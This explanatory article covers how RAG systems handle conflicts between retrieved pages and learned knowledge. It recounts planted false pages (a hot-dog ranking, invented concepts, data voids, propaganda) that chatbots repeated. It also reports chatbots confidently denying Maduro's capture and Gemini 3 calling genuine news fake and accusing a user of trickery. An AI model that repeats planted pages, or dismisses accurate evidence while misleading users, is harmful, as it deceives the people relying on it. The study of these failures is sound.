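# Defending language models against misinformation in retrieved text by relying on what they learned in training

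## What happens when a retrieved page contradicts what the model learned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from the web or a document store, and a language model writes its answer with those passages in its input. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as commercial examples. RAG lets a model use facts that are newer than its training data or too obscure for it to have learned. But language models often repeat a false statement from a retrieved page, even on a question they would have answered correctly with no page at all. Researchers have proposed a range of defences that make a model keep its learned answer in such cases. These defences can also make the model reject a correct page when what it learned is mistaken or out of date.

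### From a search to an answer

Google shows an AI Overview, a short answer that a Gemini model writes using the search engine, above its ordinary results. A 2026 New York Times article, available from the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, traced one such answer to its sources. Asked when Bob Marley's home in Kingston, Jamaica, became a museum, the Overview gave the year as 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and a Jamaican newspaper reported the opening the next day. The Overview linked to a Facebook post with photographs of a visit but no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987.

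A model's context is the text in its input, here mainly the retrieved passages. Its memory, or parametric knowledge, is what it can recall from its trained weights without any retrieved text. Researchers usually measure memory by asking the question with no passages in the input, and they call the result the closed-book answer. The article does not report Gemini's closed-book answer about the museum. If it was 1986, the question was a case of context-memory conflict, in which the context supports one answer and memory another, and the user would have got the correct answer without retrieval. If it was 1987, or a guess, no defence based on memory could have helped.

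The closed-book test must not include any passages, because even an irrelevant one can disturb recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names the director of *The Dark Knight* when asked directly, and is then asked again after an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. According to an earlier study the paper cites, six language models did not use the learned answer in more than 60% of such cases.

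Retrieval still helps far more often than it hurts. Oumi, an AI startup that tested Google's system for the newspaper, found about 91% of AI Overviews correct on a set of difficult factual questions in early 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% without retrieval on a related, fact-checked set, up from 54.5% for its predecessor. The two sets differ, and Google objects that the one Oumi used contains errors and does not resemble real searches, so the 19-point gap is only a rough guide. But it is wide enough to rule out the crudest defence, ignoring the retrieved pages.

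### Two causes and four aims

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), the standard survey of the subject, traces context-memory conflict to two causes, one of which is outdated memory, or temporal misalignment. A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, so its memory becomes outdated as the world changes. In these cases the up-to-date page is right and the model's memory is wrong. The Times article describes a possible example, although it does not establish the cause. A man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the Overview replied that there were no credible reports of the death, directly above a news story about it.

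Developers can try to update the model's memory, but the survey finds drawbacks in each approach. Editing individual facts in the weights can leave the model's knowledge inconsistent. Further training on new data is expensive and can erase older knowledge. Retrieval avoids both problems by leaving the weights unchanged, but the old answer remains in them, which makes conflicts with retrieved text inevitable.

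The other cause is misinformation, where the page is wrong and the model's memory is right, if the model learned the fact properly. Xu and colleagues associate this cause especially with facts that do not change over time, and they stress attacks in which someone deliberately plants false text where a search will find it. But the false text need not be malicious. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) recall that in May 2024 Google's search advised people to add glue to pizza sauce, faithfully repeating a joke from a forum thread.

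The survey sorts defences and other remedies by what they try to achieve:

- Methods that are faithful to context make the model follow the passage. Some train it on passages with deliberately altered facts, so that it learns to answer from the text.
- Methods that are faithful to memory encourage scepticism towards dubious passages and favour what the model learned. They include warnings in the prompt and small models trained to spot unreliable text.
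- Some methods keep the sources apart and return two answers, one from the passage and one from memory.
- Others combine the two sources into whichever single answer is most likely to be true.

Making a model follow retrieved pages conflicts with making it rely on its memory, and in their survey Xu and colleagues blame this on a failure to distinguish outdated memory from misinformation as causes of disagreement. A method designed to correct outdated memory will teach a model to follow false pages too, while one designed against misinformation will also teach it to resist pages with new, accurate information. They conclude that "blindly being 'faithful' to context or knowledge is undesirable", and note that some researchers would rather show users both answers and let them decide. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) still describes memory-faithful methods as countering misinformation through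 vigilance, which means checking whether a passage deserves belief before using it, and finds that current methods are still biased towards one source or the other.

Retrieved pages can also disagree without any of them being false. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 search queries and had experts label whether the results differed and why. Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city, so a good answer merges the sources. Whether people are fundamentally good is contested, so a good answer reports both views. The number of known exoplanets keeps growing, so the model should use the newest page. The model should disregard a source as mistaken only in cases such as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, where one page gave the date of the last episode as the date of the first.

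The little evidence available suggests that models are still poor at recognising when misinformation is the cause of a conflict. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a range of current models classified the same queries. The most accurate, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the right label for 70% of them, but its F1 score for misinformation, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, was only 25. The test included just four misinformation cases, so that score could easily change with more data.

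### Scoring a model on true and false passages

If each question has one right answer and each passage supports a single answer, four situations are possible. The situation determines what a model gains or loses by overriding the passage, meaning answering from memory against it.

| Passage | Memory | Result of following the passage | Result of answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right |
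| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The choice of source matters only in the two middle rows. A defence helps in the third, where it keeps a misleading passage from overriding the model's correct memory, and hurts in the second, where it rejects a passage that would have corrected the model.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, measure these effects separately with two scores. Accuracy given true contexts is the share of questions a model answers correctly when the passage supports the right answer. Accuracy given false contexts is the share it answers correctly when the passage supports a wrong one. They average the two scores to get an overall measure of what they call situated faithfulness, the ability to answer correctly with either kind of passage.

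A model can in principle score 100% on true contexts, because it can copy the answer from them. When every passage supports a wrong answer, the model can answer correctly only from memory, so its score cannot exceed its closed-book accuracy. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly unaided can therefore score at most 60% on false contexts, and its average over true and false contexts cannot exceed (100 + 60) / 2 = 80%. A defence that averages 75% is close to perfect for that model but would be mediocre for one with a closed-book accuracy of 95%, whose limit is 97.5%.

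Closed-book accuracy is a ceiling only when the false passage contains nothing that points to the truth, and test passages do not always meet that condition. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) took 2,250 questions with their original passages and had a model rewrite each passage to introduce an error. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 44.7% of the questions correctly without a passage, 63.0% with the altered passages, and 78.1% with the altered passages and a prompt to check for conflicts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model probably exceeded its closed-book accuracy because many alterations changed one premise but left other evidence for the right answer in place. Part of such a score therefore reflects careful reading rather than memory.

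### When overriding pays

Averaging the two accuracies treats true and false passages as equally common, which they are not in most uses. A simple mathematical model, separate from these papers, shows how much that matters. Let *q* be the share of passages that are misleading, *m* the chance that the language model's memory is right, *h* the rate at which a defence overrides false passages, and *f* the rate at which it overrides true ones.

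With a true passage, the model goes wrong only if it overrides and its memory is wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − *f*(1 − *m*). With a false passage, it is right only if it overrides and its memory is right, which happens with probability *h·m*. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives

accuracy = (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*(1 − *m*)) + *q·h·m*

A model that always follows the passage scores 1 − *q*. Subtracting this from the formula leaves the condition under which the defence does better:

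*q·h·m* > (1 − *q*)·*f*·(1 − *m*)

The left side is the share of answers that the defence corrects, and the right side is the share that it makes wrong. If *m* = 0.6 and one passage in ten is misleading, the condition becomes 0.06*h* > 0.36*f*, so the defence must override false passages at more than six times the rate of true ones. Since *h* cannot exceed 1, a defence that overrides a sixth or more of true passages cannot improve accuracy. If half of the passages are misleading, with the same *m*, the condition is 0.3*h* > 0.2*f*, and *h* need only exceed two thirds of *f*. Even a defence that overrode passages at random would then improve accuracy.

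The same defence can therefore look good or bad depending on how many of the test passages are misleading. A defence that overrides half of the false passages and a tenth of the true ones scores 63% when half of the passages mislead, against 50% for a model that always follows them. When one passage in ten misleads, it scores 89.4%, slightly below the 90% of the model with no defence. The formula also quantifies the survey's warning about blind faithfulness. A model that always follows the context scores 1 − *q*, and one that always relies on memory scores *m*. With *m* = 0.6, relying on memory scores higher only if more than 40% of passages are misleading.

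The condition is a form of Bayes' rule. Out of 100 questions with *q* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.6, there are 36 on which only the passage is right and 6 on which only memory is right. The prior odds therefore favour the passage by six to one, and the defence needs a signal strong enough to reverse them. Pham and Tran make this argument in general form. They also warn that a measure of how far the passage shifts the model's answer shows that a conflict exists, but gives no reason to prefer either source if the measure is the same whichever one is right.

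They also prove that the expected score of any rule fixed in advance changes linearly with the proportion of contexts that are right. A rule that is best when most contexts are right can do worse than another when most are wrong. A decision maker who knows the proportion can pick the best rule for it, and so never does worse on average than any fixed rule. To test this, they kept each question the same and changed only the facts supplied with it. A right answer scored one point, a wrong answer minus one and declining to answer zero, with results given on a scale from −100 to 100. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the context, or left the choice to the model, scored between 64 and 72 on right contexts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. Two methods that started from memory avoided such low scores on wrong contexts, but scored only 40 and 1 on right ones.

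Pham and Tran's system takes the share of right contexts as a setting. With the correct value, it beat the best fixed method by 21 to 26 points when between a tenth and a half of the contexts were right, but the advantage disappeared as the share approached 100%. The experimenters knew the share because they had built the mixture, whereas the operator of a web search usually doesn't know it. The system also needs a model that answers enough questions correctly without the context, which means a high enough *m* in the formula. On a set of legal questions that the model mostly got wrong unaided, the system scored 2.0, against 11.4 for simply reading the context.

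The formula makes three simplifying assumptions. It assumes that a model correctly reads any passage it follows, but models sometimes misread. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview linked to the organisation's list of members, which included Ma, but reported no record of his induction. The formula also assumes that a model is equally likely to override a passage whether its memory is right or wrong. A defence that overrides mainly when memory is reliable, as the confidence comparisons of Huang and colleagues are meant to do, will do better than the formula predicts. Finally, the formula uses a single value of *m*, although false pages may well be most common on obscure subjects, where memory is weakest. That would make overriding less useful than the formula predicts.

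Realistic values are hard to determine. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a demanding test of factual recall, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly. With *m* = 0.79 and one misleading passage in ten, *h* must exceed about 2.4 times *f*, which is much easier to achieve than six times. The queries of Cattan and colleagues give a hint about *q*. Only 5 of the 458 turned up misinformation, and 62 turned up a conflict due to outdated pages. Neither figure is an estimate of *q*, because they count queries, each with about nine results, and the researchers chose queries likely to produce conflicts. But if only one passage in a hundred were misleading, even the model with 79% recall would need *h* to be more than 26 times *f*. An attacker who targets a particular question can push *q* close to 1 for that question, in which case almost any override of a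 false passage is worth having.

Many experiments avoid the difficulty by pairing each question with one true and one false passage, as Huang and colleagues do. This sets *q* at 0.5, which makes defences that readily override the retrieved text look better than they would if false passages were rarer. In Chen and colleagues' results, ordinary RAG scored 84.9% on the original passages and 63.0% on the altered ones, while the conflict-checking prompt scored 67.2% and 78.1%. On an even mixture, the two would score 74.0% and 72.7%. If one passage in ten were altered, they would score 82.7% and 68.3%. The prompt would score higher than ordinary RAG only if more than about 54% of the passages were altered.

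## The hot-dog hoax: false pages on subjects the model knows nothing about

A model can use its memory to reject a false page only if it has learned something about the subject. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested several AI systems on a subject he had made up. As he explains in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for his personal website. He claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters, and ranked them by their results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. He put himself first, followed by some invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission.

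Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews, as well as ChatGPT, were repeating the ranking to people who asked about the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", and for a while the systems seemed to take it more seriously. This was his impression from repeated queries by him and others, not a measured rate. He also published an invented list of traffic police who excelled at hula-hooping, and chatbots repeated that too.

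Google told Germain that its ranking systems keep results "99% spam-free", and that it knew of attempts to game them and was working on the problem. On 24 February, The Donut newsletter's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. While recording the Scientific American podcast episode *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host searched for the best hula-hooping traffic police, and the Overview named two of Germain's invented officers.

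The hot-dog claim had also become hard to displace. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that ranked her first, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain thought this was mainly because other pages now mentioned his victory, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

### A live search, not poisoned training data

Some chatbots search the web when they lack details about a subject, and Germain deliberately chose a subject of that kind. He did not alter the models or plant false text in their training data, as the word "hacked" might suggest. The timing also suggests that the chatbots found his page by searching. Developers do not retrain a model overnight to include a new blog post, and the answers seemed to change again after he edited the page.

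*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports an even faster case. The Fudan University researchers paid a marketing service $14 to publicise a fictitious imaging technique. The service put up 13 posts in 28 minutes. An hour later, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao was citing one of them and repeating its made-up details.

### Why memory has no rival answer

The championship never took place, so a model cannot have learned a correct winner in training. Its closed-book answer is at best "I don't know" and at worst a guess. In the formula for when overriding helps, *m* is therefore zero, and so is the benefit *q·h·m*, however well the defence spots false pages.

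Vigilance can still help by making the model express doubt, warn about the source or decline to answer. Pham and Tran's scoring, in which declining earns zero and a wrong answer minus one, shows what declining is worth. A model with no memory of a subject that repeats every passage scores 1 − 2*q* on average. If it instead declines on a share *h* of false passages and a share *f* of true ones, its score improves when

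*q·h* > (1 − *q*)·*f*

If one passage in ten is false, declining to answer is worthwhile only if the model does so on false passages at more than nine times the rate it does on true ones. A heavier penalty for wrong answers, as might suit medical questions, would make declining worthwhile more often.

To decline selectively, a model needs some reason to doubt the page. It may have learned nothing about the championship in training, but it has learned a lot about journalists, sporting contests and websites. It could use this to recognize that an international event should be mentioned in more than one place online, or that the ranking's author had put himself first. Claude may have reasoned this way, but it may also not have searched, or not have found the page, and we can't tell which from its answer alone.

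But many true pages look just as weak. When a small shop opens, the only page about it may be one the owner wrote to praise it. A model that distrusted every page on an unfamiliar subject would lose much of the benefit of retrieval.

Models also miss signs that would be obvious to a person. ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes two papers about an invented medical condition that a researcher posted online under a false name. The acknowledgements thanked Starfleet Academy, and one paper included the words "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, by mid-April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the condition "intriguing and relatively rare", Gemini was advising people to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity was giving its prevalence as one in 90,000.

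False pages also turn up outside tests and pranks. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, ProPublica reporter Justin Elliott (2026) recounts that he was finishing a story when Google's AI answers made him think he had missed something major. The trouble involved a real company's fictional website.

### How often invented subjects get through

Researchers call a subject with few reliable pages a data void. One false page can dominate the search results for such a subject. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, Google's figures for searches about hot-dog-eating journalists were a flat line, which made the subject easy to take over. Voids also form around breaking news before reporters have established the facts, newly coined terms, old terms that reliable writers have abandoned, unusual phrasings of familiar ideas, and conspiracy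 theories that no reputable source has answered. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) takes this list from earlier work on search engines by Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd.

Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids of these five kinds, each with a harmless false claim, and published one page about each. One claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions in a neutral, excited or sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, nearly always as a cited source for part of the answer. For pages on websites that search engines could find more easily, the share was 42.3%.

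These figures count appearances, whether or not the model endorsed the claim. But the models gave a warning of any kind for only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used. When the question was sceptical, the page was slightly less likely to appear and the model was slightly more likely to give a warning. The study was large enough to rule out a big effect of tone, such as halving the odds of success, but not a small one. The false page about the heavily reported Epstein files appeared in only 11.1% of responses. That fits the idea that plentiful coverage crowds out a false page, although it is a single example.

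The larger study by Liu and colleagues covered ten search tools: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese ones. The researchers made up the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a way to reduce bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks. Before publishing anything, they checked that none of the tools gave any substantive information about it. They then posted articles about the protocol, an invented keyboard and a familiar matter of opinion on nine public websites that the tools often cited, and asked the tools questions daily for a week. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), the news report that drew attention to the study in October 2026, reported that the other two topics mostly did not appear in the tools' answers.

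| Subject of the posts | Tools that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages count only answers from the day a tool first cited a post on that subject, so they overstate what a user would have seen over the whole week. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a post and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The contrast between subjects fits the data-void explanation, because the posts about programmers competed with years of existing discussion. The keyboard was as fictitious as the protocol, but the web has many pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues caution that the subjects also differed in other ways, so they cannot isolate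 a single cause.

Southern's summary fits these three subjects, especially on the four English-language tools. All four cited the protocol, but only Perplexity cited the opinion posts and none cited the keyboard. The summary does not fit another experiment in the same paper. The researchers invented ten more subjects, including a television show, a toy and a soymilk shop, and published three posts about each. For nine of the ten, at least three tools picked up the posts. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the tools apparently misread.

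For most of these subjects, some tools had nothing to report before the posts appeared and repeated the fabrications afterwards. Liu and colleagues deleted the articles from their main experiment after 11 days, but Doubao kept citing the deleted posts about the protocol for the remaining four days of the test.

DeepSeek did not cite the posts on any of these thirteen subjects. It may have rejected them as unreliable, but it is equally possible that its search never found them. Planted details are good evidence of where a false answer came from, because the model could not have learned them elsewhere, but they are much weaker evidence of why a system avoided a false answer.

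### Propaganda with a public record

Audits of real propaganda are harder to interpret because a false claim may have reached the model through its training, through a search or both. A correct answer may come from memory, from a reliable page that the search ranked highly, or from the developer's instructions about disputed claims. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because they see only the answer and its links.

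NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. It argued that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with false stories meant to enter training data or turn up in chatbots' searches. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. They also say that it relied on obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and included in its count some answers that had identified the claims as disinformation.

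Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test in April 2025 on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They took five prompts from NewsGuard, wrote three about widely debunked claims, and wrote five about details so specific that no one was likely to have debunked them. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 responses. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

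The links to Pravda came mostly from prompts on obscure subjects. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 and the researchers' own highly specific prompts produced 20, so the prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots linked to Pravda when they could find little else, and that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of prompt.

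This is good evidence that data voids influence what chatbots retrieve, but weaker evidence about training. A model that had absorbed a Pravda story could repeat it without linking to anything. The low rate of false answers suggests that this was rare for the claims tested, but the chatbots could search the web, so the test did not measure their memory separately. The 5% does not directly contradict NewsGuard's 33%, because the prompts and scoring differed. Data voids can also be exploited deliberately, as Germain's page was an intentional falsehood that succeeded because it had no competing pages. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk regardless of what other outlets have covered.

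A later test found newer systems fairly resistant. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30 in July 2026. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, which meant challenging the claim at the start of the answer, analysing it accurately and reaching the right conclusion.

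The AI summaries above search results debunked the stories more often than not. But they left the stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary search results did, and chatbots did so least often. Google's AI Overviews mostly succeeded, while Bing's summaries mostly failed. Bing's result is based on a small sample, because it showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions. Google objected that such questions are rare and that some answers marked as failures had given useful context and links.

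All of these stories had spread widely enough for NewsGuard to fact-check them, so they were not data voids like the hot-dog hoax. Most were probably too recent for the chatbots to have learned much about them in training, so the good results more likely came from helpful search results and general caution about state media than from knowledge of the specific stories. Such caution can help when neither training nor the retrieved text settles a question. When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

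A warning is less useful if readers miss it. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count answers of this kind as debunkings.

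Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also reports that chatbots answered every prompt in NewsGuard's 2025 tests, which they had not done before. Web search improved some of the answers, but NewsGuard found the chatbots more prone to spreading falsehoods during breaking news, when reliable reports are scarce and what the models learned in training doesn't help.

### False pages in future training data

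In all the invented cases, the false claim was in a page and the model had learned nothing about the subject. Planted pages could do more lasting damage if a developer later collects them as training data, because deleting the original page would not remove what the next model had learned from it. That model might give the false claim as its closed-book answer, and comparing the page with memory would then reveal no conflict. A defence that favoured memory might even reject a correct page in favour of the planted claim.

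A piece in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that what AI systems absorb and repeat is a greater threat than the falsehoods people create with them. Some evidence suggests that a government with enough control over the media can influence models on a large scale. NPR describes a study in *Nature* which found that models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The study found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. But a state that dominates what people publish in a language has far more influence than someone who plants a few posts.

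To detect corrupted memory, researchers would need to ask the same questions with search turned off, ideally before and after a model had trained on the planted pages. The audits by Alyukov and colleagues and by NPR both left search on. Corrections can enter training data too. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that training on fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false stories. Germain's hoax is now much better documented than most, so a future model may well learn both the story of the South Dakota championship and the fact that it was invented.

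## Maduro's capture: when an assistant trusts outdated memory

The chatbots that repeated Germain's ranking trusted a false page. A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and reject a true report because it contradicts what the model learned in training. On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, after the news broke, the magazine Wired asked several AI products why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Wired tested the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes Wired's article at length. Wired also tested Perplexity, a search product marketed as giving real-time answers.

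ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen," said Maduro was still in power, and suggested that the user had been confused by "sensational headlines" or "social media misinformation". Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise, and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude first said it had no knowledge of an invasion, then searched the web and corrected itself. The AI critic Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Google's system did not make the mistake either.

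Neither Claude nor ChatGPT had learned of the capture in training, but only ChatGPT took that as evidence that it had not happened. That inference would have been reasonable for an event from 2015, which the training data would almost certainly have covered, but not for one from that morning. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University adds in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) that such a confident denial may persuade well-informed users that someone has manipulated them.

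ChatGPT's answer took the form of a debunking, the kind of response that NPR and NewsGuard looked for. Developers have good reason to encourage such answers, because chatbots often accept false assumptions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added one subtle error to each question in a set about the day's news. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. With the errors added, the best of them, Grok 4, scored 70%, and GPT-5 scored 19%. But training a model to challenge more premises would make answers like the one about Maduro more common, unless the model also learned to check recent news first.

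### Why the knowledge cutoff is only part of the explanation

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because of the models' knowledge cutoffs, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center objects that ChatGPT can search the web. When the centre asked it the same question on 5 January, it searched for recent news and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. If the cutoff were the limit, the centre argues, ChatGPT would have given outdated answers both times. The centre blames inconsistent decisions about when to search, and calls the failure a product defect.

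Live searches cost money and slow down the answer, so most products do not run one for every question. An automated routing system decides when to search, using signals from the question and the conversation, but companies do not disclose how it works. It may skip a search when the model's training is not enough to answer the question, which is a particular danger with events like Maduro's capture. If the decision depends on whether the model seems able to answer from training, a firm but outdated memory will make a search less likely just when the user needs one.

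The 5 January retest shows that ChatGPT could find the news, but not what it did on the morning of 3 January. Marcus found the problem gone within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. If so, the correct answer in the retest may be due to the patch rather than to chance variation in routing. Either explanation supports the centre's main point, since the cutoff didn't change.

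### Three failures that look alike

A user who reads a denial like ChatGPT's can't easily tell what went wrong. The system may not have searched, or it may have found accurate reports and discounted them. The model may also have misjudged the current date, so that true reports looked like fiction about the future. These failures need different remedies and can occur together.

The evidence suggests that ChatGPT gave Wired a wrong answer because it didn't search. The answer was consistent with a model working from memory alone, and the error disappeared once ChatGPT searched. Howling Infinite's personal blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* describes a similar denial later, when the writer mentioned Maduro's capture in passing during a conversation about American foreign policy. A passing remark may be unlikely to trigger a search, but one anecdote cannot establish the cause.

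Perplexity probably failed because it searched poorly or not at all. Its spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this led it to use less computation on the answer, which could then be based on outdated data. The words "as of late 2025" fit that account, since they suggest that Perplexity was using fairly recent text but nothing from that morning.

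The best evidence that ChatGPT discounted what it found comes from a separate test in Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published on 5 January. The reporter asked four chatbots whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture, but called the reports speculative and rejected the premise. Asked later whether the capture was legal, it said Trump was not the sitting US president and treated the event as fictitious.

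That last answer suggests outdated memory overrode the retrieved reports. Republic World attributes it to GPT-5.2 and gives that model's cutoff as 31 August 2025, but Trump had been president for seven months by then. The mistake fits the September 2024 cutoff in CJR's account much better. The article mostly paraphrases ChatGPT, so it is hard to judge how firmly the chatbot dismissed the reports.

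Discounting seems to be uncommon on ordinary news questions. In the main part of the Stanford study, researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports in February 2026. The best three answered more than 93% correctly. Of the 1,497 wrong answers the researchers classified, 38.8% occurred because the chatbot found no relevant material and 32.7% because it relied on a related page with different facts. When a chatbot did retrieve a correct source, it almost always answered correctly. But multiple-choice questions give a chatbot little chance to deny that an event happened, and the chatbots scored 16 to 17% lower when they had to answer in their own words.

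### When the model has the wrong year

A clear case of a model misjudging the date came in November 2025, shortly before Google released Gemini 3. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* recounts how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, told the model that the year was 2025. Gemini 3 replied that the year was 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, it called them AI-generated and listed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were fake. Karpathy then noticed that Google Search was off and turned it on. The model looked up the date, accepted that he was right and apologised for "gaslighting" him.

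Not searching was part of the problem here too, but Gemini 3 rejected accurate evidence already in its context because it had the wrong date. If the year really had been 2024, detailed news reports from 2025 could only have been fabrications. Vigilance against misinformation then made matters worse, because the model explained the authentic pages by citing flaws they didn't have.

A model's weights don't record how much time has passed since training, so unless the context supplies the date, the model has to guess. The most recent events in its training data may suggest a date close to the cutoff. The guess may even fall before the cutoff, because people keep writing about any given month for years, so the training data contains relatively little about the last few months. An earlier Google model made the same mistake. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer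 forum, a user quotes the model's reasoning, which attributed some correct 2025 dates to a faulty system clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

Access to search did not fully stop Gemini 3 from trusting outdated memory. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, reproduces some of the reasoning the model displayed before answering. Asked who led the Department of War, it found recent news pages and wrote that they suggested "alternate reality or satire". It described search results about the vice president as "almost certainly simulated". The prompt gave the correct date, 12 February 2026, but the model took the date as a further sign that someone was testing it with an invented scenario.

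Even so, it named the right person as head of the department, and the blogger found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer. It treated the real world as a hypothetical one and answered within it. This may help explain how Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7% in the Stanford study that same month despite reasoning this way. So a correct answer does not show that a model accepted the pages it used. The doubts could matter more in longer tasks, where the model must decide for itself whether to act on the news it finds.

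### What developers tell their models

One remedy is to put the missing facts in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the system prompt that its consumer apps used from 1 September 2026. Near the end, the prompt gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of June 2026, along with the current date, which is inserted automatically. It instructs Claude to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date.

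When asked about current news, including who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, warn that it may be outdated and recommend a web search. If it cannot check a claim about events after its training, it should neither confirm nor deny it. If ChatGPT had followed these rules in January without searching, it would have replied that Maduro was president when its training ended and that it could not tell whether this had changed.

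These rules mainly cover what Claude should do without search, which users can switch off, and do not explain how it should treat search results that contradict its memory. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the full prompt also contains web search guidelines that Anthropic does not publish. His source was the model itself, which described several blocks of instructions that the apps add when particular features are on.

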